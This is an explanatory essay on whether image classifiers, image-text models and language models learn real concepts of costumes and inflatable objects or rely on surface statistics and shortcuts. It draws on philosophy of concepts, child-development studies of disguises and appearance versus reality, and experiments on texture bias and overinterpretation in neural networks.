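# Concepts versus surface statistics: do learned models grasp what costumes and inflatable objects are?

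## What a costume and an inflatable object are, and what grasping them requires

A machine-learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Such systems now name the objects in photographs, draw pictures on request, hold conversations and drive cars. Researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether these systems can learn concepts of the things in their examples or only the patterns of appearance and wording that usually accompany a right answer. Costumes and inflatable objects make good test cases because they can look like things they are not.

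A street might have four things on it: a person in ordinary clothes, a person in an inflatable dinosaur suit (a baggy nylon skin that a small fan keeps full of air), a dinosaur balloon tethered outside a shop, and a plush dinosaur in the shop's window. The last three look like dinosaurs but aren't dinosaurs.

| Thing | Depicted kind | Actual kind | Material | Walks by itself? | Deflates if punctured? | Can be hurt? |
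|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | none | person | a body in clothes | yes | no | yes |
| Person in dinosaur suit | dinosaur | person | a body inside air and nylon | yes | the suit may, the wearer does not | yes |
| Tethered balloon | dinosaur | balloon | gas inside an airtight skin | no | yes | no |
| Plush dinosaur | dinosaur | toy | cloth and stuffing | no | no | no |

A thing's *depicted kind* is what its maker made it look like, and its *actual kind* is what it is. A *look-alike* is anything that resembles the members of a kind without belonging to it, such as a toy, a statue or a drawing. The person in the suit looks like the balloon, with much the same outline, the same shiny fabric and perhaps the same green, but for a driver's purposes belongs with the pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

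Few researchers have tested models directly on costumes or inflatables. Most of the evidence comes from close analogues (toys, statues, fakes, visual illusions, odd combinations of familiar things), and it applies to costumes only as far as the analogy holds.

### Why "inflatable" is the harder idea

A costume is something a person or animal wears to look like something else, such as an animal, a banana, or another sort of person. The wearer stays what it was. Visible features alone don't determine what counts as a costume, because the same jacket and cap are a uniform on a police officer and a costume on a party guest. A costume is also a separate object from its wearer, so what looks like one dinosaur is a suit with a person inside, and the two have different properties. Unlike the person, the suit is hollow and replaceable.

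An inflatable is a thin skin, airtight or nearly so, that keeps its shape because the pressure inside is higher than the pressure outside. A balloon is sealed to keep its gas in, while an inflatable suit leaks constantly at the seams and relies on a battery-powered fan to replace the lost air. A pinhole therefore ruins a balloon but has little effect on the suit, which collapses if its battery runs out.

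A costume generally changes how its wearer looks without changing what kind of thing the wearer is. "Inflatable" has no such consistent rule. It describes how an object holds its shape, and whether the object still belongs to the noun's category depends on what that category requires. An inflatable boat is a boat because it can carry people over water. An inflatable elephant lacks an elephant's biology, so it is not an elephant. An inflatable guitar is not a real guitar either, since it plays no notes. An "inflatable dinosaur costume" is both inflatable and a costume, but there is no dinosaur. Linguists call an adjective *privative* when it takes a thing out of the noun's category, as "fake" usually does in "fake gun". "Inflatable" is privative before some nouns and not others, so interpreting it correctly requires some knowledge of the things the nouns name, such as boats and elephants.

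### How the systems learn

The models discussed here are all neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights little by little so that the outputs fit a set of examples better. The models differ in the examples they are trained on and in what counts as a good fit.

An image classifier gives a photograph a score for each label on a fixed list. Its developers train it on correctly labeled photographs, then test it on others they held back. If the list contains "person" and "balloon" but nothing for costumes, the classifier's output cannot fully describe the figure in the suit.

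An image-text model works without a fixed list of categories. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and another network does the same for a caption. Each training step takes *N* images and their *N* captions, which can be paired in *N* × *N* ways. It adjusts the weights so that the embeddings of the *N* true pairs move closer together and those of the false pairs move apart. After training, a user can classify a new picture by writing several descriptions and seeing which has the embedding nearest to the picture's.

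Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's request as the caption.

A language model learns to predict missing text, usually the next word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe the result as a complex statistical model of how the words and phrases in that collection correlate. Developers then usually train the model further to give the kinds of replies users want.

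A multimodal chat model is a language model that also takes images as input. In a common design, an image network converts the picture into a series of embeddings, which the language model processes along with the words of the question. The model learns to connect pictures with words by training on captioned pictures and on answered questions about pictures.

None of these training goals explicitly distinguishes what an object depicts from what it is. Each rewards any rule that produces the right output on the examples, whatever the rule relies on.

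### Surface statistics and shortcuts

*Surface statistics* are patterns in pixels or words that correlate with a label in the training data but don't make it true. Scales, big teeth and a long tail correlate with the word "dinosaur", and in holiday photographs a street full of pumpkins might too. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a system bases on such patterns. It works on familiar data but fails when the pattern no longer holds.

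*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart perfectly in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the stars and moons elsewhere, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned position and nothing about shape.

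A *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later given, exposed this. A test on new pictures from the same source could not have done so, because all three rules pass it. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets by the tests they pass. Some of all possible rules solve the training data, some of those also solve new data of the same kind, and only the intended rule still works when the data change. The most precise version of such a test is a *minimal pair*, two items that differ only in the feature in question, such as a picture of a cow on a pavement and one of a person in a cow costume on the same pavement.

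What a system learns depends on both its examples and the assumptions its designers built in. A footnote in the same paper points out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image, could not have used the position shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because they have systematic biases too. They wrote before the largest of today's training sets existed, so this claim still has to be checked case by case for current models.

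Models can exploit shortcuts in text as well as in images. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model from Google, scored nearly as well as humans on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item asks which of two statements is consistent with an argument. For example, the argument that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote as a felon is consistent with "Grand theft auto is a felony" and not with its negation. A research group then noticed that single words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the answer. When researchers altered the items so that those words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

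*An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (Roitblat, 2024) gives a looser illustration. Roitblat asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more, and it answered that they weigh the same. The old riddle compares a pound of each, and his web searches found thousands of copies of that version but only one of his own. This was one exchange with a model that has since had several successors, and search hits are only a rough guide to training data. But this is the kind of error that reliance on surface statistics would produce, since ChatGPT gave the answer to the familiar riddle instead of the question it was asked.

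Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a laboratory anecdote about rats that seemed to distinguish subtly different colours on the walls of a maze. Rats have poor colour vision, and these were telling the walls apart by the smell of the paint.

### What having a concept might take

So a model may answer correctly about the figure in the suit because it grasps what costumes are, or because it has a habit that happens to give the right answer. Defining that grasp requires an account of what it means to have a concept, and there is no agreed account even for people.

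One tradition treats concepts as abilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes this view, the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The view is easy to apply to machines because it doesn't require finding a particular representation inside them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that it can make perfect sense to say a chess computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. Critics object that the view has trouble explaining how a thinker can have an unbounded number of thoughts, and that it explains little about the processes behind them.

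Most cognitive scientists prefer to treat concepts as mental representations. But the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science characterises these representations largely by what they let a thinker do, which is to categorise things, recombine concepts freely in new thoughts, and infer. A working definition for machines can include both the representation and the abilities: a *concept* is a representation that lets a system sort new cases correctly, combine the idea with others, and draw the inferences that follow from it.

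Others require more, but they disagree about what is missing. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human concepts as internal models that contain causal knowledge and let people predict, explain, and imagine how things might have gone otherwise. Someone with a causal model of the dinosaur suit knows that the fan holds it up, and so knows what a flat battery will do without having seen it happen. There is good reason to think that people have this kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people, including children, judge that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. It also notes that quick, unreflective sorting fits a different theory, in which people compare a thing with the typical features of a category. People too may therefore rely on surface resemblance when they are in a hurry, and it would be unfair to hold machines to a standard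 that people don't meet under the same conditions.

Grasping these concepts also requires contact with the world. Roitblat imagines a learner trained on only two sentences about a team that struggled through three quarters of a game, identical except that one ends in "won" and the other in "lost". A learner that takes meaning only from surrounding words would treat the two as near-synonyms. More text helps, but in his view it never supplies what the words are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

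Images may partly solve this problem, since an image-text model has been trained on pictures of apples as well as the word. But Roitblat does not think sensory contact is enough. A wax apple may look just like a delicious one, yet a person who believes that apples are good to eat need not believe it of the wax one. Distinguishing the two takes a small theory of what apples are.

Roitblat's case against language models is weaker where he argues that they contain only statistical relations among words because engineers built and trained them that way. A training goal determines what a network is rewarded for, but not what its weights come to encode as a result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research suggesting that the internal spaces of language models sometimes mirror structure in the world, such as the relations between colours, but adds that this does not show that the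 models understand. Roitblat himself expects that machines could come to understand, and he does not require them to have a biological brain or consciousness.

### Systematicity, combination and binding

The oldest of these demands is also the most exacting. It comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple linked units, from which today's neural networks descend. They observe that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they call this property *systematicity*. Native speakers' command of their language is always systematic, but a traveller's command of a phrase book is not, because each line can be learned without the others. The traveller can know how to say that Granny's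 cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

The best explanation, they argue, is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. A system of symbols with a grammar has such parts. In a connectionist network, as they understood it, the unit that stands for one thought has no structural relation to the unit for the other, so a network could have one thought and lack the other. Such a network could also infer *P* from "*P* and *Q* and *R*" but not from "*P* and *Q*". They conclude that because minds do not have gaps like these, the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network could be the hardware that runs a symbol system.

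Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that building or training a network so that both thoughts are always present only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory has to supply the mechanism that guarantees it. According to *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, much of the later discussion was about whether connectionists can explain systematicity without simply implementing a classical symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerned the human mind and the networks of the 1980s, so it cannot settle in advance what a far larger network does after training. Experimenters can still use it to decide where to look for gaps, which should appear where training examples were few if a system has stored combinations one by one.

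Such experiments measure compositional generalisation and binding. *Compositional generalisation* is the handling of a new combination of familiar parts, such as a cat in a tapir costume. *Binding* is keeping track of which property belongs to which object. A system that detects "cat", "tapir" and "costume", but not which animal is dressed as the other, cannot distinguish a cat dressed as a tapir from a tapir dressed as a cat. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly argue that it would be very strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

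### Two camps, and three working tests

The debate over language models grew out of these older ones. Mitchell and Krakauer describe both sides as they stood around the time ChatGPT appeared. One camp took fluent conversation and high scores on language tests as signs of real, if incomplete, understanding. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Others in this camp held that a word's meaning comes from its role among other words, which a language model can learn. The opposing camp replied that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. On this view, people who credit a model with understanding fall for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users believed it understood them.

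In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed. The question was about what is possible for models trained on text alone, so the figures don't show whether any existing model understands language, let alone one that also takes images.

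The hardest question that Mitchell and Krakauer raise is whether it would still make sense to call correlations spurious, or solutions shortcuts, if a vast store of correlations did everything that understanding does. Under the definition above it would not, since a shortcut is a rule that fails when the regularity breaks. Roitblat would disagree. He compares two lawyers who passed the bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers, and argues that only the first knows any law. But the memoriser would fail on the first question whose answer they had not memorised, so much of the dispute is about choosing the right questions. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes a similar approach. It notes that Mitchell and Krakauer do not define understanding, and proposes a framework that one fills in by specifying questions, answers and explanations.

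The working definition implies three tests for costumes and inflatables. A system that passed all three would satisfy people who judge understanding by abilities. People who require a causal model or contact with the world would still ask how it passed, although a shortcut would have to be remarkably good to pass all three.

A system should distinguish what a thing is from what it depicts. Shown a person in a dinosaur suit, it should be able to report both that the figure looks like a dinosaur and that it is a person. Dinosaurs are too easy a test in one respect, because no *Tyrannosaurus* is alive. A system could follow the rule "a dinosaur in a street photograph is never real" and be right every time without any concept of a costume. A cow is a better subject because real cows exist, so the system has to accept them as well as reject people in cow costumes.

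A model that grasps these concepts should also handle new combinations. Inflatable dinosaur suits are popular, so a large training set may contain many photographs of them, and a right answer about one may be little more than recall. The training set is less likely to include a cat in a tapir costume. Swapping the animals, to show a tapir in a cat costume, tests whether the model keeps track of which animal is the wearer and which is the costume.

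The remaining test is whether the system infers the right consequences from pictures or words. It should infer that the balloon will blow away if the tether snaps, that the person in the suit will be injured if a car hits them, that an inflatable boat can carry passengers, and that an inflatable elephant doesn't need feeding. A model's training data may include a lot of text about balloons and pins, so it is better to test it with questions that few people have answered in writing, such as what happens to the person in the dinosaur suit when the battery runs out halfway across the road.

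## How children and adults judge disguised things

Psychologists have tested children with disguises since at least the 1960s, and their results give a human standard for judging machines. That standard is imprecise, because three-year-olds often fail simple questions about disguises, and adults disagree with one another once a story changes more about an animal than its coat.

### Masks and dressing up

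In a 1969 study by the psychologist De Vries, an experimenter put a fierce dog mask on a cat. Children aged three to four were deeply confused about what the animal was. De Vries concluded that they believed the cat had turned into a dog because they had not yet fully developed the concept of identity, the idea that a thing can stay what it is while its looks change.

Hulsken and colleagues (2001), in *Distinguishing Between Appearance and Reality in a Dressing-Up Game*, proposed that the children may instead have known the animal was a cat but been unable to keep two conflicting descriptions of it in mind while an adult questioned them. To test this, the researchers asked three- and four-year-olds to distinguish a disguised experimenter's pretend identity from the real one. The children did so in only 44 per cent of cases, but they could give the person's real identity in 77 per cent. So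 in about a third of cases, a child knew who the person really was but still failed to distinguish that from the pretend identity.

That counts against the idea that young children generally believe in transformations. It doesn't rule this out for every child, since in 23 per cent of cases they could not give the real identity either. An adult in fancy dress may also be easier to identify than a cat in a mask, because most children have played at dressing up.

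### The sponge that looks like a rock

In the 1980s the psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues turned this problem into a standard test. They showed a child a sponge painted to look like a rock and asked what it "really and truly" is and what it "only looks like". A child passes by answering both questions correctly. *All Great Ape Species and Two-and-a-Half-Year-Old Children Discriminate Appearance From Reality* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2014) reports that children typically pass by age four, and that Mandarin-speaking children improve at the same ages and make the same errors.

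Children can misjudge a sponge that looks like a rock in two ways. Some go by appearance and call it a rock. Others say that it is a sponge and also looks like a sponge. This second mistake, called intellectual realism, cannot come from relying too much on appearance, because the child ignores appearance altogether. A model would make the same mistake if it classified someone in a dinosaur suit as a person who does not look like a dinosaur.

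In *Insides and Essences*, Gelman and Wellman (1991) showed three- and four-year-olds pictures of an orange, a lemon and an orange balloon, and asked which of the other two looked more like the orange and which had the same kinds of insides as the orange. Other sets, such as a pig, a cow and a piggy bank, worked the same way. The three-year-olds averaged about 7 correct answers out of 12 and the four-year-olds nearly 9, where guessing would give 6. Neither age group favoured appearance, since the children mistakenly said that things with the same insides looked alike about as often as they mistakenly said that look-alikes had the same insides.

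A child can evidently grasp that a balloon and an orange differ inside before knowing what is in either. Children often didn't know the details, and one answered that a balloon has little balloons inside.

Critics of Flavell's test have argued that three-year-olds fail because the questions are hard to follow. Some evidence for this comes from a 1971 experiment, cited by Karg and colleagues, in which four- to six-year-olds judged two sticks that an optical illusion made look longer or shorter than they were. In a version without words, 58 per cent succeeded, but only 30 per cent answered both spoken questions correctly.

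Karg and colleagues went further and removed nearly all the language. They placed a long stick and a short one under a board that hid so much of the long one that it looked shorter. Children of two and a half, and apes of all four great ape species, chose the longer stick if they had seen both uncovered earlier, but not if they had seen them only under the board. This control condition illustrates that nobody can see through a disguise without the right evidence. Remembering a length is easier than knowing what kind of thing something is, so children who chose the longer stick might still fail with a costume.

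In *Object Individuation in the Absence of Kind-specific Surface Features*, Cacchione, Abbaspour and Rakoczy (2020) tested whether young children can keep track of a food's kind when its appearance no longer reveals it. They gave children two foods, one of which the children preferred, and then altered both until they looked identical. Of the groups aged 14, 18, 23 and 36 months, only the oldest reliably kept track of the preferred food.

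Yet 14-month-olds had done well in an easier experiment by some of the same researchers. A toy that could be turned inside out went into a box looking like a rabbit and came out looking like a carrot. Infants who had never seen the toy before kept searching the box, as if a rabbit were still inside. Infants who had already seen how it turned inside out did not, which suggests that knowing the mechanism changed how they interpreted the same appearance.

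### The raccoon and the tyre

It's fairly easy to think of an animal under a mask as unchanged, because the mask comes off. In 1989 the psychologist Frank Keil published experiments with more drastic disguises. A teaching video from JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiment demonstrations, describes one of his stories. A raccoon is altered step by step until it is black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. The child then has to say whether it is a raccoon or a skunk. In another story, a tyre is made into a rubber shoe.

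Children of five, seven and nine generally agree that the tyre has become a shoe, but their answers about animals change with age. Five-year-olds tend to waver or go by the new appearance, while nine-year-olds say the raccoon is still a raccoon.

Keil also tried a version with costumes, which Asplin (1998) describes in *Children's and Adults' Ability to Generalize Properties to Novel Objects*. Keil told two- and three-year-olds that one animal or object was only wearing a costume that made it look like another. The three-year-olds understood that it had not changed, but the two-year-olds did not. This seems to conflict with De Vries's results, possibly because Keil asked only what the thing was, and Hulsken and colleagues found that children of about this age usually answer that question correctly.

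People judge that the raccoon is still a raccoon after the treatment but that the tyre is no longer a tyre. The usual explanation is that they think about natural kinds, such as animals, plants and minerals, differently from artefacts, the things people make. Kelemen and Carey (2007) describe adults as assuming that tigers, gold and stars have deep, hidden properties that explain their visible ones, an assumption psychologists call *essentialism*. People can assume this without knowing what the hidden properties are. Their judgements of artefacts depend more on what the objects are for. In Asplin's example, people still see a straightened banana as a banana, but they see a straightened boomerang as a stick.

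Judging costumes requires both ways of thinking. The rule for animals applies to the person in a dinosaur suit, while the rule for artefacts applies to the suit, as it does to an inflatable boat. A bedsheet with two eyeholes can become a ghost costume because someone has made it into one. A system that had learned only that a new appearance never changes what a thing is would correctly judge that the wearer is still a person, but would fail to recognise that the bedsheet has become a costume.

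Asplin repeated Keil's experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and added animals and plants they were unlikely to know. One was the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. In the story, surgeons made it look like a goose. The seven-year-olds usually said that everything had changed and that the offspring would take after the new appearance. The ten-year-olds and adults often said that the animals and plants had not changed and would have offspring of the original kind. Participants judged the unfamiliar kinds the same way as the familiar ones.

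Asplin concluded from this last result that people must have a general rule with open slots, roughly "a member of any species has young of that species". She argued that simple neural networks of the time could not follow such a rule, because a network that had never had "hoatzin chick" as a correct answer would have learned not to give it. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, hers doesn't settle what much larger networks can learn. Unfamiliar animals are still a good test, because nobody can answer by remembering what young a hoatzin has after surgery.

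The age at which children stop being fooled is less certain. Gelman and Wellman report that Keil's second graders, about seven years old, already said that a skunk altered to look like a raccoon was still a skunk. Asplin's seven-year-olds mostly made the opposite judgment. Gelman and Wellman also suspected that Keil's task underestimated younger children, because it made them choose between two identities, which can puzzle philosophers, and showed them a misleading appearance.

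They therefore asked four- and five-year-olds simpler questions, such as whether a dog would still be a dog, and could still bark and eat dog food, if you took out its blood and bones or if you took off its fur. For the dog and other things whose insides matter, the children said in 72 per cent of cases that losing the insides would change what the thing was, compared with 35 per cent for losing the outside. When the question was about what the thing could still do, the figures were 92 and 29 per cent. The children therefore took some account of what was beneath the surface, even at an age when many of them might have called the altered raccoon a skunk.

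### Adults do not follow one rule

Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007) found in *Metamorphosis* that not all adults judge things by a hidden essence. They revisited a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, in which toxic waste made a bird-like creature look and act like an insect, although its offspring were still bird-like. Rips's participants rated the changed creature as more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird, which many researchers took as evidence that people categorise by something deeper than resemblance.

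Rips's average ratings for what the creature was lay close to the middle of the scale. That could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the participants were sure it was a bird and the other half were sure it was an insect. Hampton and colleagues gave 32 students 16 new stories, such as one about a hummingbird-like animal that came to look and act like a bee. The students rated which of the two animals each creature was more typical of and which it was more likely to be. The researchers found Rips's pattern again, but also found that individuals differed systematically in how they categorised the animals.

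In a second experiment, separate groups answered the two questions, and the difference between typicality and membership disappeared. Few people gave essentialist answers. In a third experiment, the researchers left out the offspring, and most participants judged by appearance and behaviour alone. Even when the researchers put the offspring back and asked directly about a change of kind, strict essentialist answers were rare.

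Hampton and colleagues think most people track a network of causes, in which an animal's inner workings produce its looks and behaviour. If toxic waste has changed those workings, it is reasonable to say that the animal has become something else, whatever its offspring look like. A costume doesn't change the wearer's inner workings, so these results give no reason to think that adults would take a person in a dinosaur suit for a dinosaur. But the results show that people give different answers in harder cases, so it is unfair to mark a model wrong there for departing from a single "human" answer.

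### A face for a quarter of a second

All these tasks let people deliberate. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and Dynamic Processing of Face Pareidolia in the Human Brain*, measured what happens before people have time to think, using the faces they sometimes see in fruit or other objects. These objects look like faces only by accident, so they are analogous to costumes rather than examples of them.

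The researchers used 96 photographs, of which 32 showed objects with an illusory face, 32 showed matching objects without one, and 32 showed human faces. Online raters scored how easily they could see a face in each photograph on a scale from 0 to 10. The illusory faces averaged 6.3, the matching objects 0.7 and the human faces almost 10. Another 22 people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second while sensors recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. The researchers then compared the patterns of activity for different photographs.

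About 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, objects with illusory faces evoked a brain response more like the response to human faces than ordinary objects did. By about 250 milliseconds, the response to them was like the response to other objects. Wardle and colleagues interpret this as a fast face detector, biased toward false alarms over missed faces, followed by a correction. Viewers still see the face long after that, so the correction doesn't erase the resemblance.

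In brain scans of a separate group, activity in areas specialised for faces distinguished the objects with illusory faces from the matching ones, while activity in areas specialised for objects and scenes did not. Wardle and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that activity in part of the visual system is more similar for a cow-shaped mug and a cow than for that mug and other mugs. People still know that the cow-shaped mug is a mug, so finding that one layer of a neural network groups costumed people with dinosaurs would not show that the whole network mistakes them for dinosaurs.

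### What a fair comparison with a model needs

People and models need to answer the same questions. An image classifier that must choose one label for the person in the suit cannot give the two answers that Flavell asked children for. Wording also matters, as the difference between "typical of" and "likely to be" showed. Researchers should therefore give people and models the same items in the same words, and report how much the people disagree instead of assuming one correct human response.

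People and models should also have comparable time to answer. A classifier responds after a single pass, so the closer human comparison is someone who glimpses a picture and answers at once. Adults who can study the picture for a minute are a better match for a chat model that can reason in writing before it replies. The 250 milliseconds in Wardle's experiment don't set an exact time limit for either comparison, because participants were judging whether the pictures were tilted, not saying what was in them.

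A single photograph may not show enough to tell what a disguised thing is. The toddlers with the covered sticks needed to see them uncovered, and the infants with the rabbit-carrot needed to see it turn inside out. In the street, a person can watch the dinosaur walk, look at it from behind and hear the fan. A fair test either gives the model video, several views or a written history, or uses only photographs that people can judge correctly without other information. Checking photographs this way is sensible for any set of look-alike images. A language model may already have read about Keil's raccoon, so researchers who test models with his stories also need new ones, with animals as obscure as the hoatzin.

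## Image classifiers and the cues they use

An image classifier shown a person in a dinosaur suit only has to choose one label from a fixed list. Many rules can do this well on photographs like those it was trained on, and researchers have spent nearly a decade trying to find out which ones the networks learn.

### Why training permits shortcuts

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce an average over the training pictures:

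training error = (1/*n*) × [loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*)]

Here *n* is the number of pictures, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the rule that the network currently follows. The loss grows as the rule's output gets further from the correct label. The formula includes only the training pictures, so two rules that give the same outputs on those pictures have the same training error, however much they differ on other pictures. Which rule the network learns depends on other things, such as its design, its random starting weights and how easy each rule is to compute.

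In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 500 photographs of balloons and 500 of people to train a classifier to tell them apart. In these photographs, 495 of the balloons are glossy, as are 5 of the people, who are wearing inflatable suits. The rule "glossy means balloon" correctly classifies 495 balloons and 495 people, or 99 per cent of the training set, and it should do about as well on new photographs from the same source. But if the developer tests the rule on 100 people in glossy inflatable suits, it labels them all as balloons, for an accuracy of 0 per cent.

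Looking for a face or a pair of shoes would be a better rule, but training does little to teach it once the network has learned to use gloss. Classifiers usually output probabilities, and 495 of the 500 glossy things in the training set are balloons. A network that has learned only about gloss will therefore give "balloon" a probability of 99 per cent for anything glossy, including the person in the suit. Under the most common loss, the push towards learning another cue depends on the gap between 1 and the probability of the correct label, summed over all the pictures. At the start, when the network gives both labels 50 per cent, the gaps add up to 500. Once it has learned about gloss, they add up to 990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.99, or 19.8, so even a perfect cue gets only about 4 per cent of the push it would have had at the start.

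With longer training, a network may still learn the better rule, but a large network can also remove its remaining errors by memorising the ten exceptional photographs. Its training accuracy then reaches 100 per cent without any improvement in how it classifies new photographs of people in suits.

### What the early experiments found

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tested whether image classifiers rely on surface statistics by altering pictures in ways that barely affect human recognition. They used Fourier analysis, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of light to fine detail. In one set of pictures, they removed the finest waves, which caused a slight blur. In another, they removed about a tenth of the waves, chosen at random but the same for every picture.

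On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a 200-layer network trained on ordinary pictures misclassified 5 per cent of new ordinary pictures and 23 per cent of blurred ones. The same design trained on the randomly filtered pictures misclassified 6 per cent of pictures filtered the same way and 34 per cent of blurred ones, a gap of 28 points. The gaps were the same or up to about 2 points larger with 92 layers, so extra depth hardly helped. On photographs of house numbers, the largest gap was about 8 points.

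A network trained on blurred pictures got only 7 per cent of them wrong, so blurring hadn't destroyed the information needed to classify them. The other networks had learned to depend on fine detail, or on the particular mixture of spatial frequencies in their training pictures. Jo and Bengio judged from samples that people could still recognise the objects, but did not measure human accuracy.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested the use of outlines more directly in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network's top answer matched the outline in 5 cases, the surface in 4 and neither in the other 31, so this experiment doesn't show that VGG-19 relied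 on either cue.

Baker and colleagues' later experiments are more informative. The networks could not recognise glass figurines, which are more like inflatables than most test pictures are. Both have the shape of one thing and the material of another. When the researchers disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the local features, human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they made small changes along the contour, people still recognised the objects easily, but the networks could no longer classify them. They concluded that the networks used the way neighbouring edges fit together and had no access to the overall shape.

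Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known of these experiments in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Four networks classified the same images. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the surface.

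| Observer | Shape answers | Surface answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, gave the cat with elephant skin a 64 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant. One reason may be that classifying ImageNet photographs rarely requires information about the whole object. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right category among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

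A network can also classify a photograph confidently when little of the object is visible. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues removed pixels from a photograph step by step, keeping those that mattered most to the network's answer. Inception v3, another ImageNet network, needed on average only 9 per cent of the pixels to remain at least 90 per cent confident. The remaining pixels clustered along the borders of the photographs, although the objects are usually near the middle. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. By analogy, a network might recognise a parade balloon partly by the street around it.

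These pixels carry statistical information. A new network trained and tested only on such pixels classified 71 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the original network on whole pictures. But a trained network had chosen which pixels to keep, so their positions may have carried some information about how it classified the whole picture. Also, a network that can classify a picture from its border may still use the middle when it has both.

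Carter and colleagues also found good evidence that training data don't determine which rule a network learns. On CIFAR-10, they kept only the 5 per cent of each image's pixels that mattered most to one network's classification, and that network classified 95 per cent of these fragments correctly. A second network, with the same design and training data but different starting weights, classified 26 per cent correctly. Both networks did well on whole images, but they used different patterns.

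### An inflatable elephant as a cue-conflict image

A photo of an inflatable vinyl elephant is a cue-conflict image that requires no editing. The outline shows an elephant, while the shiny skin and welded seams show what the object is made of. Standard scoring counts the shape answer as correct, or at least as the human answer, but "elephant" is wrong if the question is what the object is. A network that relied on the surface and answered "balloon" would be right about the object's actual kind, even if it had learned nothing about elephants or balloons except that balloons are glossy.

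A person in an inflatable dinosaur suit is hard to recognise because the outline resembles a dinosaur's and the surface resembles a balloon's. The evidence for a person is in smaller details, such as the shoes or a face behind a plastic window. With a furry bear costume, both the outline and the surface resemble a bear's. Making a classifier more sensitive to shape could therefore help it recognise what a costume depicts without helping it detect the wearer.

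The human figure of 95.9 per cent doesn't measure judgements about what something really is, either. Geirhos and colleagues told participants to click on the category they saw in the picture, and didn't ask them whether a cat with an elephant's skin was a real cat.

The same problem affects ImageNet-R, a large test set that does contain many look-alikes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced the set, which has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. The images came mainly from Flickr searches for terms such as "plush object", "toy", "sculpture" and "origami". They are a distribution shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet's collectors were told to gather photographs and leave out paintings and drawings, as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains.

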